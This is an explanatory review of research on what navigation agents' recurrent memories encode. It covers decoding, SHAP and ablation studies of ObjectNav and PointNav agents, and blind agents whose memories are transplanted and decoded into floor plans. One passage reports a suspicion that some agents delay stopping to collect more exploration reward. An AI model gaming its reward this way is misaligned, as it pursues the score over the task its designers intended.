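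At each step, the researchers recorded the agent's memory along with facts about the scene, which they call concepts. These include whether the agent can reach the spot two grid steps straight ahead, whether the target is visible, the target's distance and direction, how far the agent has moved from its start, and which places it has already visited.

The decoders are *gradient-boosted decision trees*. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual memory units, such as whether unit 40 is above 0.3, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the remaining errors. Such a decoder can use thresholds and combinations of units that a linear decoder would miss. It may therefore extract information that the agent's own policy, which is much simpler, can't use.

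For this reason, the researchers ran the same decoders on untrained networks. If a decoder does as well on a network with random weights as on the trained one, the information came from the inputs, and training added nothing the decoder could detect.

To find out which units a decoder relies on, they used *SHAP scores*. Suppose a decoder predicts a target distance of 3 m on average when it knows nothing about the memory. Knowing only unit A changes the prediction to 2 m, knowing only unit B changes it to 2.6 m, and knowing both changes it to 1.5 m. Unit A lowers the prediction by 1 m if it comes first and by 1.1 m if it comes after B, so its score is −1.05 m. Unit B's score is −0.45 m, and the two scores add up to the whole change of −1.5 m. With n units, the score of unit i is

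$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all units, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when the decoder knows only the units in S. The fraction weights each group so that every order of adding the units counts equally.

SHAP scores measure how much each unit contributes to the decoder's predictions, which doesn't show whether the agent itself uses that unit. To test this, the researchers masked the highest-scoring units while the agent navigated and measured how its performance changed.

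### The object-goal agents

The better ObjectNav agent succeeded in 45.8% of runs. The target's distance, direction and visibility could be decoded more accurately from trained memories than from the controls, and the same was true of the reachable space ahead and the agent's visit history. The agent's displacement from the start could not be decoded more accurately from trained memories than from the controls.

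This roughly fits the task, which requires the agent to remember where it has searched but not how to get back to the start. The agent also has to work out where the target is from the category name and the camera image, because no sensor provides its location. The network therefore computes the target information in its memory.

The GRU's memory includes information from the current image, so a decoder could recover the target's distance even if the agent forgets a chair as soon as it turns away. Successful decoding therefore doesn't necessarily show that the network remembered the distance.

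Visit history is harder to infer from a single image, so decoding it is better evidence of memory. But an agent could tell that it has been somewhere before by keeping a rough map, recognising an earlier view, or detecting that it has been stuck in one place for several steps. The agent's displacement from the start could not be decoded, which counts somewhat against a map centred on the starting point, though the agent could have stored positions relative to something else.

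When Dwivedi and colleagues removed ten units associated with the target, the agent's SPL fell sharply. Because these units encoded a quantity that no sensor supplied, this is the study's best evidence that an ObjectNav agent uses what the decoders found. However, the fall in SPL doesn't show which skill the agent lost. The agent might have failed to recognise the target, recognised it but failed to approach, or stopped in the wrong place.

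### When the goal is already in the input

The PointNav agent succeeded in 92.5% of runs, and the distance and direction to its goal were easy to decode. Both could also be decoded from untrained networks, because a sensor supplied them at every step.

It may seem odd that a network with random weights preserves anything useful, but a GRU does so by construction. It calculates its new memory as

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\,n_t$$

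where h is the memory, n is a new candidate memory computed from the current inputs and the old memory, and z is a number between 0 and 1 for each unit that sets how much of the old memory to keep. If the random weights are small, z stays near 0.5, so about half of the memory comes directly from the latest candidate. The goal readings are scrambled with everything else in that candidate, but a flexible decoder can learn to unscramble them.

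Older inputs fade quickly in an untrained GRU. The candidate state from ten steps ago directly contributes only about 0.05% of the current hidden state. An untrained GRU is therefore a good control for information from the agent's current and most recent observations, and anything decodable from much earlier in the run probably depends on training.

Input leakage of this kind can mislead later studies too. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two robot policies that follow written instructions. Linear decoders identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, although the robots often failed to select that object. The decoders used the parts of the network that represent the instruction, so the target's name was already in their input. The result rules out loss of the name at that stage as an explanation for the failures, but it doesn't show that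 the policy acted on the name.

For the PointNav agents, distance from the start is more revealing than distance to the goal, because it was decodable from the trained agents even though the sensor didn't report it. This is odd, since an agent whose goal vector is always up to date doesn't need its distance from the start.

The agent may track its own movement, but it could also get a fair estimate of its distance from the start by remembering the first goal reading. Suppose the goal was 6 m away at the start and is 2 m away now. The agent must then be between 4 and 8 m from its start, and close to 4 m if its route was fairly direct. Distance from the start also tends to increase with time, so even a count of steps would help a decoder. All three explanations involve some memory of the past, which makes this the clearest sign of memory in the PointNav results, but only tracking movement requires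 anything like path integration.

Removing just six units associated with the distance to the goal had a drastic effect on the PointNav agent. The experiments with replaced sensors had already suggested that the agent steers by its goal vector, so cutting the connection to the sensor would presumably ruin its navigation too. I think the removal shows that the agent relies on this input and that the input reaches the policy through these units, but not that the agent learned a concept of goal distance.

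The small number of units is still informative. The network could have spread the reading over many units, in which case the loss of six should have done little harm. The SHAP scores alone couldn't establish this, because a boosted tree that has found one good unit may ignore a dozen near-copies of it. The drop in performance suggests that there weren't enough copies to make up for the loss. (Removing units can also do damage by putting the memory into a state that never occurred in training, whatever those units normally carry.)

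### Disabling the camera or the goal sensor

Removing units tests where the network carries information. Dwivedi and colleagues also disabled the agents' camera or goal sensor, which tests where that information comes from.

The effect of turning off a sensor is easiest to predict when the decoded quantity comes from only one sensor. Only the goal sensor reports the distance to the goal, so a decoder should fail to recover that distance when the goal sensor is off but still recover it when the camera is off. The pattern should be reversed for open space ahead, because the goal vector doesn't directly measure where walls are. The goal sensor does provide some information about obstacles, though, because if the agent tries to move forward and its goal reading doesn't change, it has hit something.

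The test is more useful for distance from the start, which an agent might estimate from changes in the goal reading or from how the scene moves past the camera. If the agent can still estimate this distance without the camera, the goal readings are enough. If it can still do so without the goal sensor, it must be using vision or a sense of elapsed time.

Agents never encounter a disabled sensor in training, so a poor result with one could mean either that the network had no other source of information or that the unfamiliar input disrupted its memory. Failure without the goal sensor also wouldn't show that PointNav agents can't remember a goal, because they received a fresh goal vector at every step and were never rewarded for keeping a copy.

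Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, applied a more gradual version of the test to four agents that follow written route instructions and store a selection of past camera images. They blurred a growing share of the stored images, starting with the oldest, and measured how far each agent's planned path shifted and turned. Two of the agents, CorrectNav and DualVLN, became more sensitive as more images were blurred and as the route went on, so they apparently draw on their whole history. The other two, AwareVLN and NaVILA, depended more on recent images. AwareVLN writes out its reasoning, which may preserve a record of its progress when the images are blurred.

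This kind of test is easier when the agent stores its past observations as separate images. A GRU mixes them all into one vector, so a researcher can't blur the agent's memory of the kitchen without affecting its other memories.

### Comparing the two agents

The two kinds of goal seem to have led to different memories. The ObjectNav agent stored information about the target and the places it had visited, and the PointNav agent stored its distance from the start. This is a better comparison than most because the agents shared a simulator and a type of memory, but they differed in more than their goals.

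The PointNav agent's goal sensor also gives it information about its position, because the reading changes as the robot moves. The ObjectNav agent received only a category name, which stayed the same throughout. The PointNav agent may have stored its distance from the start because it had better data about its own motion, not because its goal was a displacement. One way to check would be to give the ObjectNav agent the distance and direction to an irrelevant point in the room and decode its memory again.

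Because the goal vector was refreshed, these agents also never had to update the goal's coordinates themselves, which is the task that makes PointNav interesting for studying memory. The experiment therefore can't show how a network represents a displacement goal it has to remember. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) comes closer to answering that question, partly by decoding collisions from agents without cameras.

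The agents also differed in skill, with the PointNav agent succeeding about twice as often. An ObjectNav agent that fails in more than half its runs may lack a record of its displacement because the task doesn't require one, or because the agent hasn't learned enough to build one. Later agents did much better in the same simulator. *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (Eftekhar, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 70.0% and 78.4% in iTHOR for two ObjectNav agents trained in 10,000 generated houses. No one seems to have repeated the iSEE analysis on agents this capable.

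Replaying paths makes the comparison between networks fair, but it puts each agent in situations that its own policy would have avoided. A trained agent that would have turned left at an obstacle, but instead receives the view from a collision, may have an unusual memory state. The decoders show what the memory can hold on a person's route, while the removal experiments show how the agent behaves on its own route, where its memory may differ.

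### Is the improvement over untrained networks due to navigation?

Untrained networks are a fair control for whether decoded information comes straight from the agent's inputs, but a weak one when those inputs are images. A random visual network distorts the image, so almost any training would make walls and objects easier to decode.

*Simple but Effective* (2021) tested what visual networks encode without any navigation training, using frozen networks trained on labelled images (ImageNet) or captioned images (CLIP). A classifier using CLIP's features judged whether objects were within reach with 67.7% accuracy, compared with 63.8% using the ImageNet network's. Accuracy at estimating free space was 31.5% with CLIP and 28.7% with ImageNet. These figures come from single images, without recurrent memory.

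When reachable space is easier to decode from a trained agent than from a random one, the improvement could come from better vision, from the memory, or both. A control with a trained visual network and a random GRU would help separate the two. This ambiguity is less of a problem for visit history, because no single image shows where the agent has been.

### Later attempts to decode object-goal agents

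Ye and colleagues decoded their own ObjectNav agents a year before iSEE, with partly different results. They trained linear decoders on 300 runs in training buildings and tested them on 300 runs in new ones. The decoders could recover, only roughly, the elapsed time and the largest share of the view the goal had filled so far. The same method turned up little evidence of the distance to the goal, the room the agent was in, or how long it had been there.

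Being able to decode elapsed time supports the suspicion that some agents delay stopping to collect more exploration reward, since an agent needs some sense of time to do that sensibly. The largest past view of the goal was easier to decode from an agent whose last stage of training rewarded only success. This supports the suspicion too, because that agent had more reason to remember a goal it had passed.

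The distance to the target was decodable in iSEE but not here, likely in part because iSEE's boosted trees can use relationships that a linear decoder can't. Another likely reason is the difference in environments. In a single room the target is often in view, whereas in a Matterport3D house it may be several rooms away, and an agent that hasn't found it can't know the distance. If the environments explain the difference, the two studies' findings about the agents are consistent, and the iSEE decoders were mostly detecting targets that the agent could see.

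Another measurement by Ye and colleagues suggests that these memories follow the current view closely. They measured how sharply the memory vector and the encoded observations each changed direction from one step to the next. These changes were strongly correlated in every part of the memory except the one trained to predict how much new space the agent would cover. That prediction requires information about places no longer in view, which may be why this part followed the current view less closely.

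Eftekhar and colleagues decoded information from the GRU's input, so their results concern what the agent perceives rather than what it remembers. They compared two agents. The ordinary one passes 1,568 numbers describing the image, the goal and the last action to its memory. The other has a bottleneck that first reduces this description to a weighted mix of 256 learned codes, each 10 numbers long. The table gives the results of linear decoders on 10,000 frames. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false reports.

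| Quantity decoded | Ordinary agent | Agent with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 125 object categories are in view (F1) | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Which of the 16 goal categories are in view (F1) | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Whether the goal is visible within 1 m (accuracy) | 87% | 92% |
| Distance to a goal less than 5 m away, in five ranges (accuracy) | 29% | 31% |

The agent with the bottleneck navigated better, with a success rate of 73.7% against 67.7% in new generated houses, although far less could be decoded from its input to memory. A representation from which more can be decoded therefore isn't necessarily better for the task. The lost information was mainly about objects the agent wasn't looking for.

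The researchers also looked for frames that the network encoded similarly. For a frame in which the goal was a vase close to the camera, the nearest matches in the bottleneck agent were other frames with the goal in plain view, even when that goal wasn't a vase. In the ordinary agent, the matches tended to share a wooden table on the left. The bottleneck agent seems to represent "the goal is here" in much the same way for different categories. The target units in iSEE may do something similar.

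Neither distance score is impressive, given that guessing among five equally common ranges would be right 20% of the time. The visibility scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the goal was within 1 m, because a decoder that always predicts "no" would score well if such frames were rare.

Other researchers have given ObjectNav agents a memory that is easier to inspect. The agent in *Object Goal Navigation with Recursive Implicit Maps* (2023) stores a grid of vectors, one for each map cell, and updates it as it moves. The system can predict a map of the explored area from this grid. An agent with an ordinary recurrent state did worst on every measure in the comparison. The grid agent still performed well without readings of its own position, apparently because it could update the map from what it saw. Because the grid was built into the agent, the experiment shows that a spatial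 memory helps with searching, but not whether a plain GRU would develop one.

### The missing study of image-goal memory

There appears to be no equivalent study of an ImageNav agent with a recurrent memory. Monaci and colleagues decode relative pose from the visual network, before its output enters the memory. The closest study is Muryy and colleagues' analysis of Zhu and colleagues' agent, which has no recurrent memory.

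Muryy and colleagues decoded from the 512 numbers that the network computes from the current view and the goal image. If these numbers worked like a map, they should be similar for nearby positions. Zhu and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.62 between distance in the room and distance in the network's representation. Muryy and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.67, only when they compared states with the same goal and viewing direction. The correlation across all pairs of states was 0.09 in the same bathroom scene and between 0.14 and 0.24 in the other three rooms.

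A decoder could still recover the agent's position. To test how orderly the representation was, the researchers averaged the states from two positions and decoded the result, which should give the point halfway between them. In a hand-built representation based on the angles between visible points, the error grew steadily as the two positions moved apart, as expected from a geometric code. The trained network's error did not grow steadily with distance.

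This agent was trained in the same rooms, so its position information may come from recognising familiar views. Researchers could try to decode the displacement to the goal from the memory of a recurrent agent that navigates unfamiliar buildings. They could test whether the displacement can be decoded once the current view overlaps with the goal photograph, and whether it stays in memory and continues to update correctly after the agent turns away.

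## Maps in the memories of blind agents

The PointNav agents that Dwivedi and colleagues decoded could see the walls around them and received a new goal vector at every step, so a decoder could have taken much of its information from the latest inputs. Blind agents provide a cleaner test, because any information about walls in their memory must come from their earlier movements. Erik Wijmans, who had led the DD-PPO work, and five colleagues trained blind agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* and concluded that they build maps. Wijmans at first thought the team had designed the experiments incorrectly, according to Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023).

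### What the agent receives

The agent's only sensor is GPS+Compass. At every step, the network receives the goal's coordinates, the agent's position and the agent's heading, all in the episode frame, along with the previous action. The goal's coordinates stay the same throughout the episode, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. The DD-PPO agents received the goal already converted to the egocentric frame, but the blind agent's network has to learn the subtraction and rotation needed to work out which way the goal lies.

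The paper describes the agent as sensing only its own movement, or egomotion. The task is somewhat easier than that suggests, because the simulator adds up the movements without error and gives the agent the total. The researchers also supplied the distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m, because the agent didn't learn to stop reliably without it.

The memory is a three-layer LSTM. Each layer carries two lists of 512 numbers from one step to the next, for a total of 3,072 numbers. No part of the network is laid out like a map. As in DD-PPO, the agents earn reward for getting closer to the goal and stopping there. The researchers trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings and tested them on 1,008 runs in 18 others. The goals were 1.2 to 30 m away, the shortest path was always at least 10% longer than the straight line, and the agents had up to 2,000 steps per run.

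### Reaching the goal without sight

| Agent | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 0.629 |
| Bug algorithm that is told which way to turn | 100% | 0.46 |
| Agent with a depth camera, trained on HM3D | 94.0% | 0.83 |

The blind agent reached the goal about as often as the sighted one, but by longer routes. This success rate is weak evidence that the blind agent has a map, because the Bug algorithm, which heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way, always succeeded without one.

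The SPL is more interesting because the blind agent took shorter paths than the researchers' version of the Bug algorithm, even though an oracle tells that algorithm at each wall whether left or right is better. However, the Bug algorithm uses no information about how buildings are usually laid out. A network trained in 483 buildings could have learned how far apart doors usually are, or when to leave a wall early. This would shorten its paths in a new building even if it remembered little about that building.

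The agent also followed walls, staying close to one for most of each run, although the reward favours speed. The researchers suggest it did this because a blind agent can locate obstacles only by bumping into them, and because it starts every run in a building whose layout it doesn't know.

### One building in global coordinates

To test the second reason, the researchers trained agents in three buildings, each agent in only one, and gave them the goal and their own pose in the global frame. The agents learned the shortest paths, with an average SPL of 0.99 during training, and did not follow walls. They failed every time in any other building.

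In the global frame, a position always has the same surroundings. If (12, 7) is just inside the kitchen door, it is there in every run, so the network can store the best action for each position in its weights and needs no memory of the current run. In the episode frame, (3, 0) may be a doorway in one run and a wall in the next, so the weights can hold only general strategies, and the network has to keep anything specific to the building in memory.

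The experiment changed the number of buildings and the coordinate frame together, so we can't tell how much of the change in behaviour came from the frame alone. Training an agent in one building with episode coordinates would help separate their effects. That agent could learn the floor plan, but it would have to work out where in the building it had started, perhaps by bumping into a few walls.

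### Detecting collisions

The agent has no touch sensor, but it can infer a collision if it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. To do this, the network must compare its current position with the previous one, which is no longer in its input.

In new buildings, a linear decoder was 98% accurate at identifying from the agent's memory whether the last action had caused a collision. The researchers compare this with 50% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline if collisions are rare, because always answering "no" would then score well above 50%.

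They then trained the decoder with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, and kept the ten units, out of 3,072, with the largest weights. These ten were enough for 96% accuracy. When the researchers plotted their activity so that similar states lay close together, the states formed four clusters: collisions, unobstructed forward steps, left turns and right turns.

The network evidently detects collisions, though no sensor signals them, and represents them compactly in units the paper calls collision-detection neurons. The researchers didn't report switching these units off, as Dwivedi and colleagues did with the target units of their ObjectNav agents, to see whether the agent would keep pushing against walls. The claim that the agent relies on these particular units is therefore plausible but untested.

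### How far back the memory reaches

Detecting a collision requires remembering only one step. To test whether the agent uses older information, the researchers limited its memory after training. Before each action, they cleared the memory and replayed only the last *k* readings.

With *k* = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. This makes sense because a single reading contains the agent's position and the goal but no sign of a wall, so the agent can't tell that it is stuck. Performance improved until *k* reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 m on average.

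An agent may behave oddly when its memory is cut in a way that never happened in training, so the researchers also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These agents did better than those whose memory was cut after training, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, they did worse than an agent with no limit.

The agent therefore benefits from information that is hundreds of steps old, though the test doesn't show how much information it keeps. Bug1 can take hundreds of steps to circle an obstacle and stores only a few numbers while it does so, but deleting them halfway round would ruin its performance too. A blind agent that remembered only which wall it was following and where it first hit that wall might depend on long memory in the same way.

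### The memory transplant

To see what else the memory holds, the researchers gave it to a second agent. They modelled the experiment on a 1973 study in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When free to collect the food, the chimpanzee took shortcuts instead of retracing the person's route.

In the simulated version, a trained agent travels from a start S to a goal T in a building it has never seen. The researchers save its memory when it stops. They then place a recipient agent at S, facing the way the first agent faced on arrival, and copy the saved memory into it. The recipient sets off for T. Both agents use the same coordinates, so a wall that the first agent hit at (3, 1) is also at (3, 1) for the recipient.

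The recipient has the same design as the first agent but its own weights. It is trained with reward over many such transplants in the training buildings, so it can learn to read the first agent's memory. The first agent gets no reward for the recipient's success, so it can't learn to leave helpful information behind.

Two control recipients went through the same training. One started with a memory of all zeros. The other started with the memory of an untrained LSTM with random weights that the researchers had moved along the trained agent's path.

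| Agent travelling from S to T | SPL |
|---|---|
| First agent, all runs | 0.629 |
| First agent, only the runs it completed (calculated) | about 0.66 |
| Recipient with an empty or untrained memory | about 0.72 |
| Recipient with the trained agent's memory | 0.850 |

The paper emphasises the rise in score from 0.629 to 0.850, but the memory accounts for only part of it. The researchers dropped the runs in which the first agent failed (about 5% of the total) from the recipients' test, because those runs left no completed trip to repeat. Dropping them from the first agent's score as well raises it to about 0.66. A recipient with an empty memory scores higher still, at about 0.72. The paper doesn't explain why, but the recipients' separate training could be the cause. The best estimate of the memory's effect is the remaining gap of 0.13 between recipients with an empty memory and those given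 the first agent's. The memory also raised the success rate by 4 percentage points.

A gain of 0.13 is still large, since it removes nearly half of the inefficiency that remains with an empty memory. But I don't think it supports the paper's statement that a blind agent's memories are "as valuable as having vision". The paper compares the recipient's 0.85 with 0.84 for the best sighted agents, which were entering the building for the first time, while the recipient had a record of a successful trip between the same two points.

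The untrained memory helped no more than the empty one. Like the untrained GRUs in the previous section, a random LSTM should lose old inputs quickly, so this control mainly shows that the last few readings before T were not enough to help. The first agent must have learned during training to keep something useful from earlier in the run.

### The return trip and the shortcuts

A recipient returning from T to S did as well as one repeating the original trip. This counts against the memory being only a list of actions, because the recipient would have to read the list backwards and swap left and right. But a list of places can be followed in either direction, especially by a recipient that always has its exact position, so the return trip doesn't distinguish a map from a remembered route.

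The recipient's path also left out many of the first agent's detours. To measure this, the researchers calculated

$$\text{detour removal} = D(A \to R) - D(R \to A)$$

where A is the first agent's path, R is the recipient's path, and D(A → R) is the average walking distance from a point on A to the nearest point on R. Suppose the first agent covers a 12 m route but also goes 4 m into a dead end and back, and the recipient follows the same route without the dead end. The 8 m of detour lie 2 m from the recipient's path on average and make up 40% of the first agent's path, so D(A → R) is 0.8 m. Every point on the recipient's path lies on the first agent's, so D(R → A) is zero and the score is 0.8 m.

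On the original trip, the score was 0.52 m with the trained memory, 0.21 m with an empty one and 0.23 m with an untrained one. The results for the return trip were almost the same, so the recipient with the trained memory avoided detours better than the controls did.

The evidence that recipients cross unexplored space is weaker. In runs where the first agent had done worse than average, the recipient's path averaged 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on the return trip. The researchers take this to mean that the memory contains inferences about places the first agent never visited, such as the open floor in the middle of a room. But 0.32 m is little more than one forward step, and the paper gives no equivalent figure for the control recipients. A recipient with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path, because it would have no record of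 that path.

The inference may also take place in the recipient. It has trained in hundreds of buildings and could have learned that rooms are usually open in the middle. Such a recipient can cut the corner between two stored points on adjacent walls, even if the memory contains nothing about the floor between them.

In a harder version of the transplant, the researchers also switched off the recipient's GPS+Compass. The recipient had only the transplanted memory and its previous actions, so it had to track its position by dead reckoning. It often completed trips of up to 5 m. The return trip was easier because the recipient started out facing away from S and could make progress by turning round and driving forward. The memory therefore contains enough information to guide a short trip without any sensor, though a bearing and a distance would suffice for many trips of that length.

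### Drawing a floor plan from the memory

The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking each cell of a grid as free or blocked. They counted only cells within 2.5 m of the agent's path.

They scored each predicted plan by its overlap with the true plan, meaning the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The overlap averaged 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained network's. If the predicted and true areas are the same size, an overlap of 32.5% means they share about half of their area, and 12.5% means a little over a fifth.

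In one example, the agent had travelled along a wall, and the decoder drew a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor, although the agent had never touched the second wall. The decoder had learned from many buildings, and in most of them a long wall beside a walkable strip is one side of a corridor. The second wall may therefore come only from the decoder's training and not from the agent's memory. The researchers accept that predictions about unvisited places also depend on the typical structure of buildings.

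Much of the plan could be inferred from the agent's path alone, since every place the agent has passed through must be free of obstacles. Other decoders show that the memory contains this path. They estimated the agent's position 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when given the memory from a different run. A useful control would be a decoder that receives only the agent's recorded path. If it drew equally good plans, there would be no reason to think that the memory contains a plan as well as a path.

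An even simpler baseline would mark every scored cell as free. If the overlap refers to free floor, this baseline's score would be the share of those cells that are free. Along a straight corridor 1.5 m wide with no walkable space behind its walls, that share is 30%, close to the trained agent's average of 32.5%. The gap between trained and untrained memory is good evidence that learning to navigate adds spatial information, but the trained agent's score is much weaker evidence that the map is accurate.

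### Forgotten detours

The researchers marked detours by hand in 216 of the agent's runs, counting any stretch that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the runs contained at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m. The agent's past positions were harder to decode when they lay on a detour, so the researchers concluded that the agent forgets detours and keeps what matters for reaching the goal.

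This would help to explain the recipient's shorter paths, but the measurement has a weakness. The researchers divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and current positions, so an error of 1 m counts as 0.25 if the past position is 4 m away and as 1.0 if it is 1 m away. A loop brings the agent back near places it has already been, so the same error in metres can look worse on a detour. Decoders also tend to predict typical movements, and detours are less typical.

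The recipient's behaviour also doesn't show whether the memory omits a dead end or marks it as one. The recipient would skip a dead end that was omitted, but it might also skip one that was marked.

The researchers also tried to decode where the agent would go next. The decoders predicted its location 10 steps ahead better than chance. Further ahead, they made large errors when the agent was about to turn back. These errors make sense, since an agent that knew a corridor was a dead end would have no reason to enter it.

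### The same test on a sighted agent

The researchers repeated the map decoding with the depth-camera agent from DD-PPO and got contradictory results.

| Memory used by the decoder | Overlap with the true map | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained sighted agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained sighted agent | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the decoder's accuracies on free and blocked cells. The untrained network did slightly better on overlap, but the trained one did clearly better on balanced accuracy.

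The two scores can disagree because some kinds of guessing raise overlap. Suppose 43% of the scored cells are free and a decoder marks every cell as free. Its overlap is 43%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it gets all the free cells right and all the blocked ones wrong. The untrained network's scores are close to these. Balanced accuracy is probably the better guide here, and it suggests that the trained memory contains some information about the layout.

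That information may still not be a map. The untrained agent also had an untrained visual network, so part of the difference could come from the trained agent's better encoding of the last few depth images, which show the room where the agent stopped. The researchers describe the result as inconclusive, and add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser record, such as which places connect to which, and rely on its camera for the details.

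### Why a camera might make the map harder to find

The paper argues that maps emerge only when the task has no "trivial" solution. A blind agent has to remember a wall it has already found in order to avoid it, while a sighted agent can look again. The global-coordinate experiment fits this idea, since agents that could memorise a fixed route for each position stopped exploring along walls. But the researchers didn't decode maps from those agents, so this evidence is indirect.

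The paper does not test two predictions that follow from this explanation. If sight replaces memory, limiting a sighted agent's memory to a few dozen steps should do little harm, and shortening the range of its camera should make maps easier to decode. The researchers didn't try the transplant on sighted agents because those agents already take nearly perfect paths. That is true in Gibson buildings, but the sighted agent compared with the blind agents had an SPL of 0.83, so a transplanted memory could still help somewhat.

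The two agents also differed in their non-visual inputs. The blind agent received its own position in the episode frame at every step, while the DD-PPO agent received only the egocentric goal vector. The decoder had to produce an allocentric map. The blind agent can store a wall found at (3, 1) without any geometric calculation, because the wall stays at (3, 1). The sighted agent would have to work out its position from changes in the goal vector, then convert each wall from the camera's view to fixed coordinates. These inputs might have made the sighted agent's map harder to decode, even if that agent needed a map just as much as the blind one.

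*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this conversion is difficult for ordinary recurrent networks. In the test, a simulated robot moves at random while the network receives the coordinates of landmarks relative to the robot's current pose, a yes-or-no label for each landmark, and the robot's exact movement. At the end, the network must list the labels in order and give every landmark's position relative to the robot's final pose.

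LSTMs and GRUs recalled the labels perfectly but misplaced the landmarks, especially those from early in the sequence. Two newer designs known for long memory, S4 and Mamba, were worse still at positions. The researchers then made a small change to the LSTM. A standard LSTM forms new content for its memory by adding a term from the current input to a term from the old memory. Theirs also multiplies the sum by a second term from the input:

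$$g_t = \tanh\bigl(s_t \odot (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\bigr), \qquad s_t = W_s x_t + b_s$$

Here x is the input, h is the old memory, the W and b terms are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element. Rotating a remembered point means multiplying its coordinates by the sine and cosine of the latest turn, so it makes sense to add a term that multiplies the memory by the input. With this term, the position errors stayed low for both early and late landmarks.

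The change also improved navigation by 23.5% over existing recurrent networks for a robot with a depth camera navigating mazes and other complex spaces. Since better spatial memory helped a robot that could see, sighted agents may have a use for a map but fail to build a good one with an ordinary LSTM. Yang and colleagues also found that their network learned positions more slowly than order. They suggest that a network may settle early on solutions that don't need positions, which is similar to the blind-agent paper's explanation.

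They describe the finding about blind agents as limited to "binary contact sensing" and say it doesn't extend to visual input. Both claims are too strong. The blind agent had no contact sensor and had to infer collisions from its position, and the test on the sighted agent was inconclusive rather than negative.

### What counts as a map

Whether the blind agents have maps depends on what counts as a map. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* uses the word to mean any spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. The transplant experiments come fairly close to showing that the agents have maps in this sense, although a list of useful places could also explain much of their behaviour.

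In 1978, the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel defined a *cognitive map* more strictly. An animal with such a map can reach a goal from any starting point without being told its own position, and the map depends on particular cells in the hippocampus. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't fully meet this definition, because their agents are always given their position and never have to locate themselves on the map by recognising a place.

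Each transplant also tested only one pair of endpoints, S and T. Remembering a route from S to T would help with trips between them, but a map should also help with trips to a third place, such as a room the first agent passed along the way. The evidence for a map would be much stronger if the recipient also did better than the controls on such trips.

In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2024) show that good navigation alone is not enough to conclude that an agent has a cognitive map. They trained simulated agents without memory to find a hidden goal in a square arena with four distinguishable walls, a task that researchers often assume requires such a map. Each agent saw only which wall lay in each direction, and chose its speed and turn from that view. Some drove in straight segments and turned sharply when two corners appeared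 at particular angles, while others looped and spun towards the goal. When the agents also received distances to the walls, they drove almost straight to the goal.

The goal and the walls were the same in every run, so these agents resemble the blind ones trained in a single building with global coordinates. In both cases, training can store the layout in the network's weights, so a high success rate or a direct path isn't enough to show that an agent has a map. The result is consistent with the finding that memoryless blind agents fail in new buildings.

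Exact motion sensing may also have made maps unusually useful. The blind agents' movements and position readings were free of noise, and the researchers list the effect of noisy movement as an open question. When McGuire and colleagues added noise to a robot's estimate of its motion, Bug algorithms that stored places did worse than one that stored nothing. Remembering a wall at (3, 1) doesn't help an agent that is wrong about where (3, 1) is. Training with noisy positions might therefore produce agents that rely less on stored places, or that learn to use those places to correct their position estimates.

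Apart from the ten collision units, the paper doesn't identify where or how the LSTM stores spatial information. It is also unclear why the information remains at the end of a run, when the first agent no longer needs it. The agent may keep the layout in case it has to turn back, or the information may persist only because nothing overwrites it.

Wijmans told Georgia Tech that mammals, insects and now AI agents all build maps, so mapping may be the natural solution to navigation. This would resemble convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop the same feature independently. But the paper notes that scientists disagree about whether ants and bees form maps, and the study covered only one type of network in one type of building, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

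### The closest thing to a replication

No independent group appears to have repeated the transplant with blind agents in scanned buildings. The nearest experiment is in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025). Its agent has a GRU memory and moves through random mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, seeing only the cells next to it. Each time the agent reaches the goal, the researchers return it to the start but leave its memory intact. The agent's paths get shorter with repeated trips through the same maze, much as the transplant recipient's path was shorter than the first agent's.

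The researchers also changed the agent's memory directly. The agent normally settled on a successful route after about 250 steps, but it took only about 50 when they inserted memory states that corresponded to the best route. It still took about 50 steps when they kept only the parts of the memory most closely related to the shape of the path and randomised the rest. When they randomised those parts instead, it took about 250 steps again.

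These interventions are good evidence that the agent uses its memory to choose a route. But unlike the blind agents in the transplant experiment, this agent was rewarded during training for remembering a maze, because it kept its memory between trips. The inserted states also came from the best route through the maze, so they could have worked by specifying that route, without containing a map of the maze around it.

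## Later decoding studies: reference frames, plans and use of the map

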